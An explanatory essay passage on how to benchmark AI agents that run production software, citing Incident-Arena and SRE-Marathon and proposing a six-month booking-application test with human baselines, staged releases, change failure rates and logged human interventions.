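Most tests of whether agents can operate software give them software they didn't build. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), for example, agents repair faults in real business applications, including the online shop software Saleor. A script checks each repair while simulated customers keep using the application, or after a restart, and fails any repair that changes more than it should. *Incident-Arena* also cites another benchmark, R2Act, in which between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair.

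*SRE-Marathon* (2026) comes closer to an engineer's actual work. Faults arrive continuously and increasingly often, so several can be active at once, and the agent must decide which to deal with first. Many come from changes to the code or settings, as in real services.

Evidence from months of real use is scarcer. Bun's Rust version has been in use since June, but an expert oversaw its creation.

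### Six months of a booking application

A benchmark for production software could have an agent build the tennis club's application, put it on a server and look after it for six months. Simulated members would use it every day, and the graders would arrange the rest:

| What happens | What the graders record |
|---|---|
| Members book, cancel and pay, often at the same moment | Double bookings, lost payments, loading times and memory use as the data grow |
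| The club asks for a change every two weeks, such as a fifth court or guest bookings | Whether old functions and stored bookings survive, and what each change costs |
| A server crashes, or the payment service stops responding | How long members cannot book, and whether any bookings disappear |
| Attackers try to read or change other members' data | Successful attacks, and the time until the agent fixes the fault |
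| At the end, programmers who have never seen the code add the same feature to every version | Hours needed, and whether they would accept the code |

Human teams would build and run the same application under the same conditions. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether three outages in six months was a bad result.

The agent would also need rules for releasing changes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends that benchmarks specify who approves a change and what triggers its reversal. The club's agent might have to offer each new version to a tenth of the members first and withdraw it if errors rose above a set limit.

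One useful measure is the change failure rate, which *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) defines as the share of releases linked to a failure in use that needs repair within seven days. If two of the application's 26 weekly releases failed, the observed rate would be 7.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 25%. Ten different applications with the same failure rate would narrow the range to about 5% to 12%, provided the failures were independent.

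Six months is also a long wait, because companies replace their models faster than that. The graders could compress the test into a week by speeding up the simulated members and the computer's clock, and the agent would still have to handle the spring time change and expiring security certificates. They would also have to log every human intervention, because the AI isn't running the application alone if an engineer restarts it every Monday.
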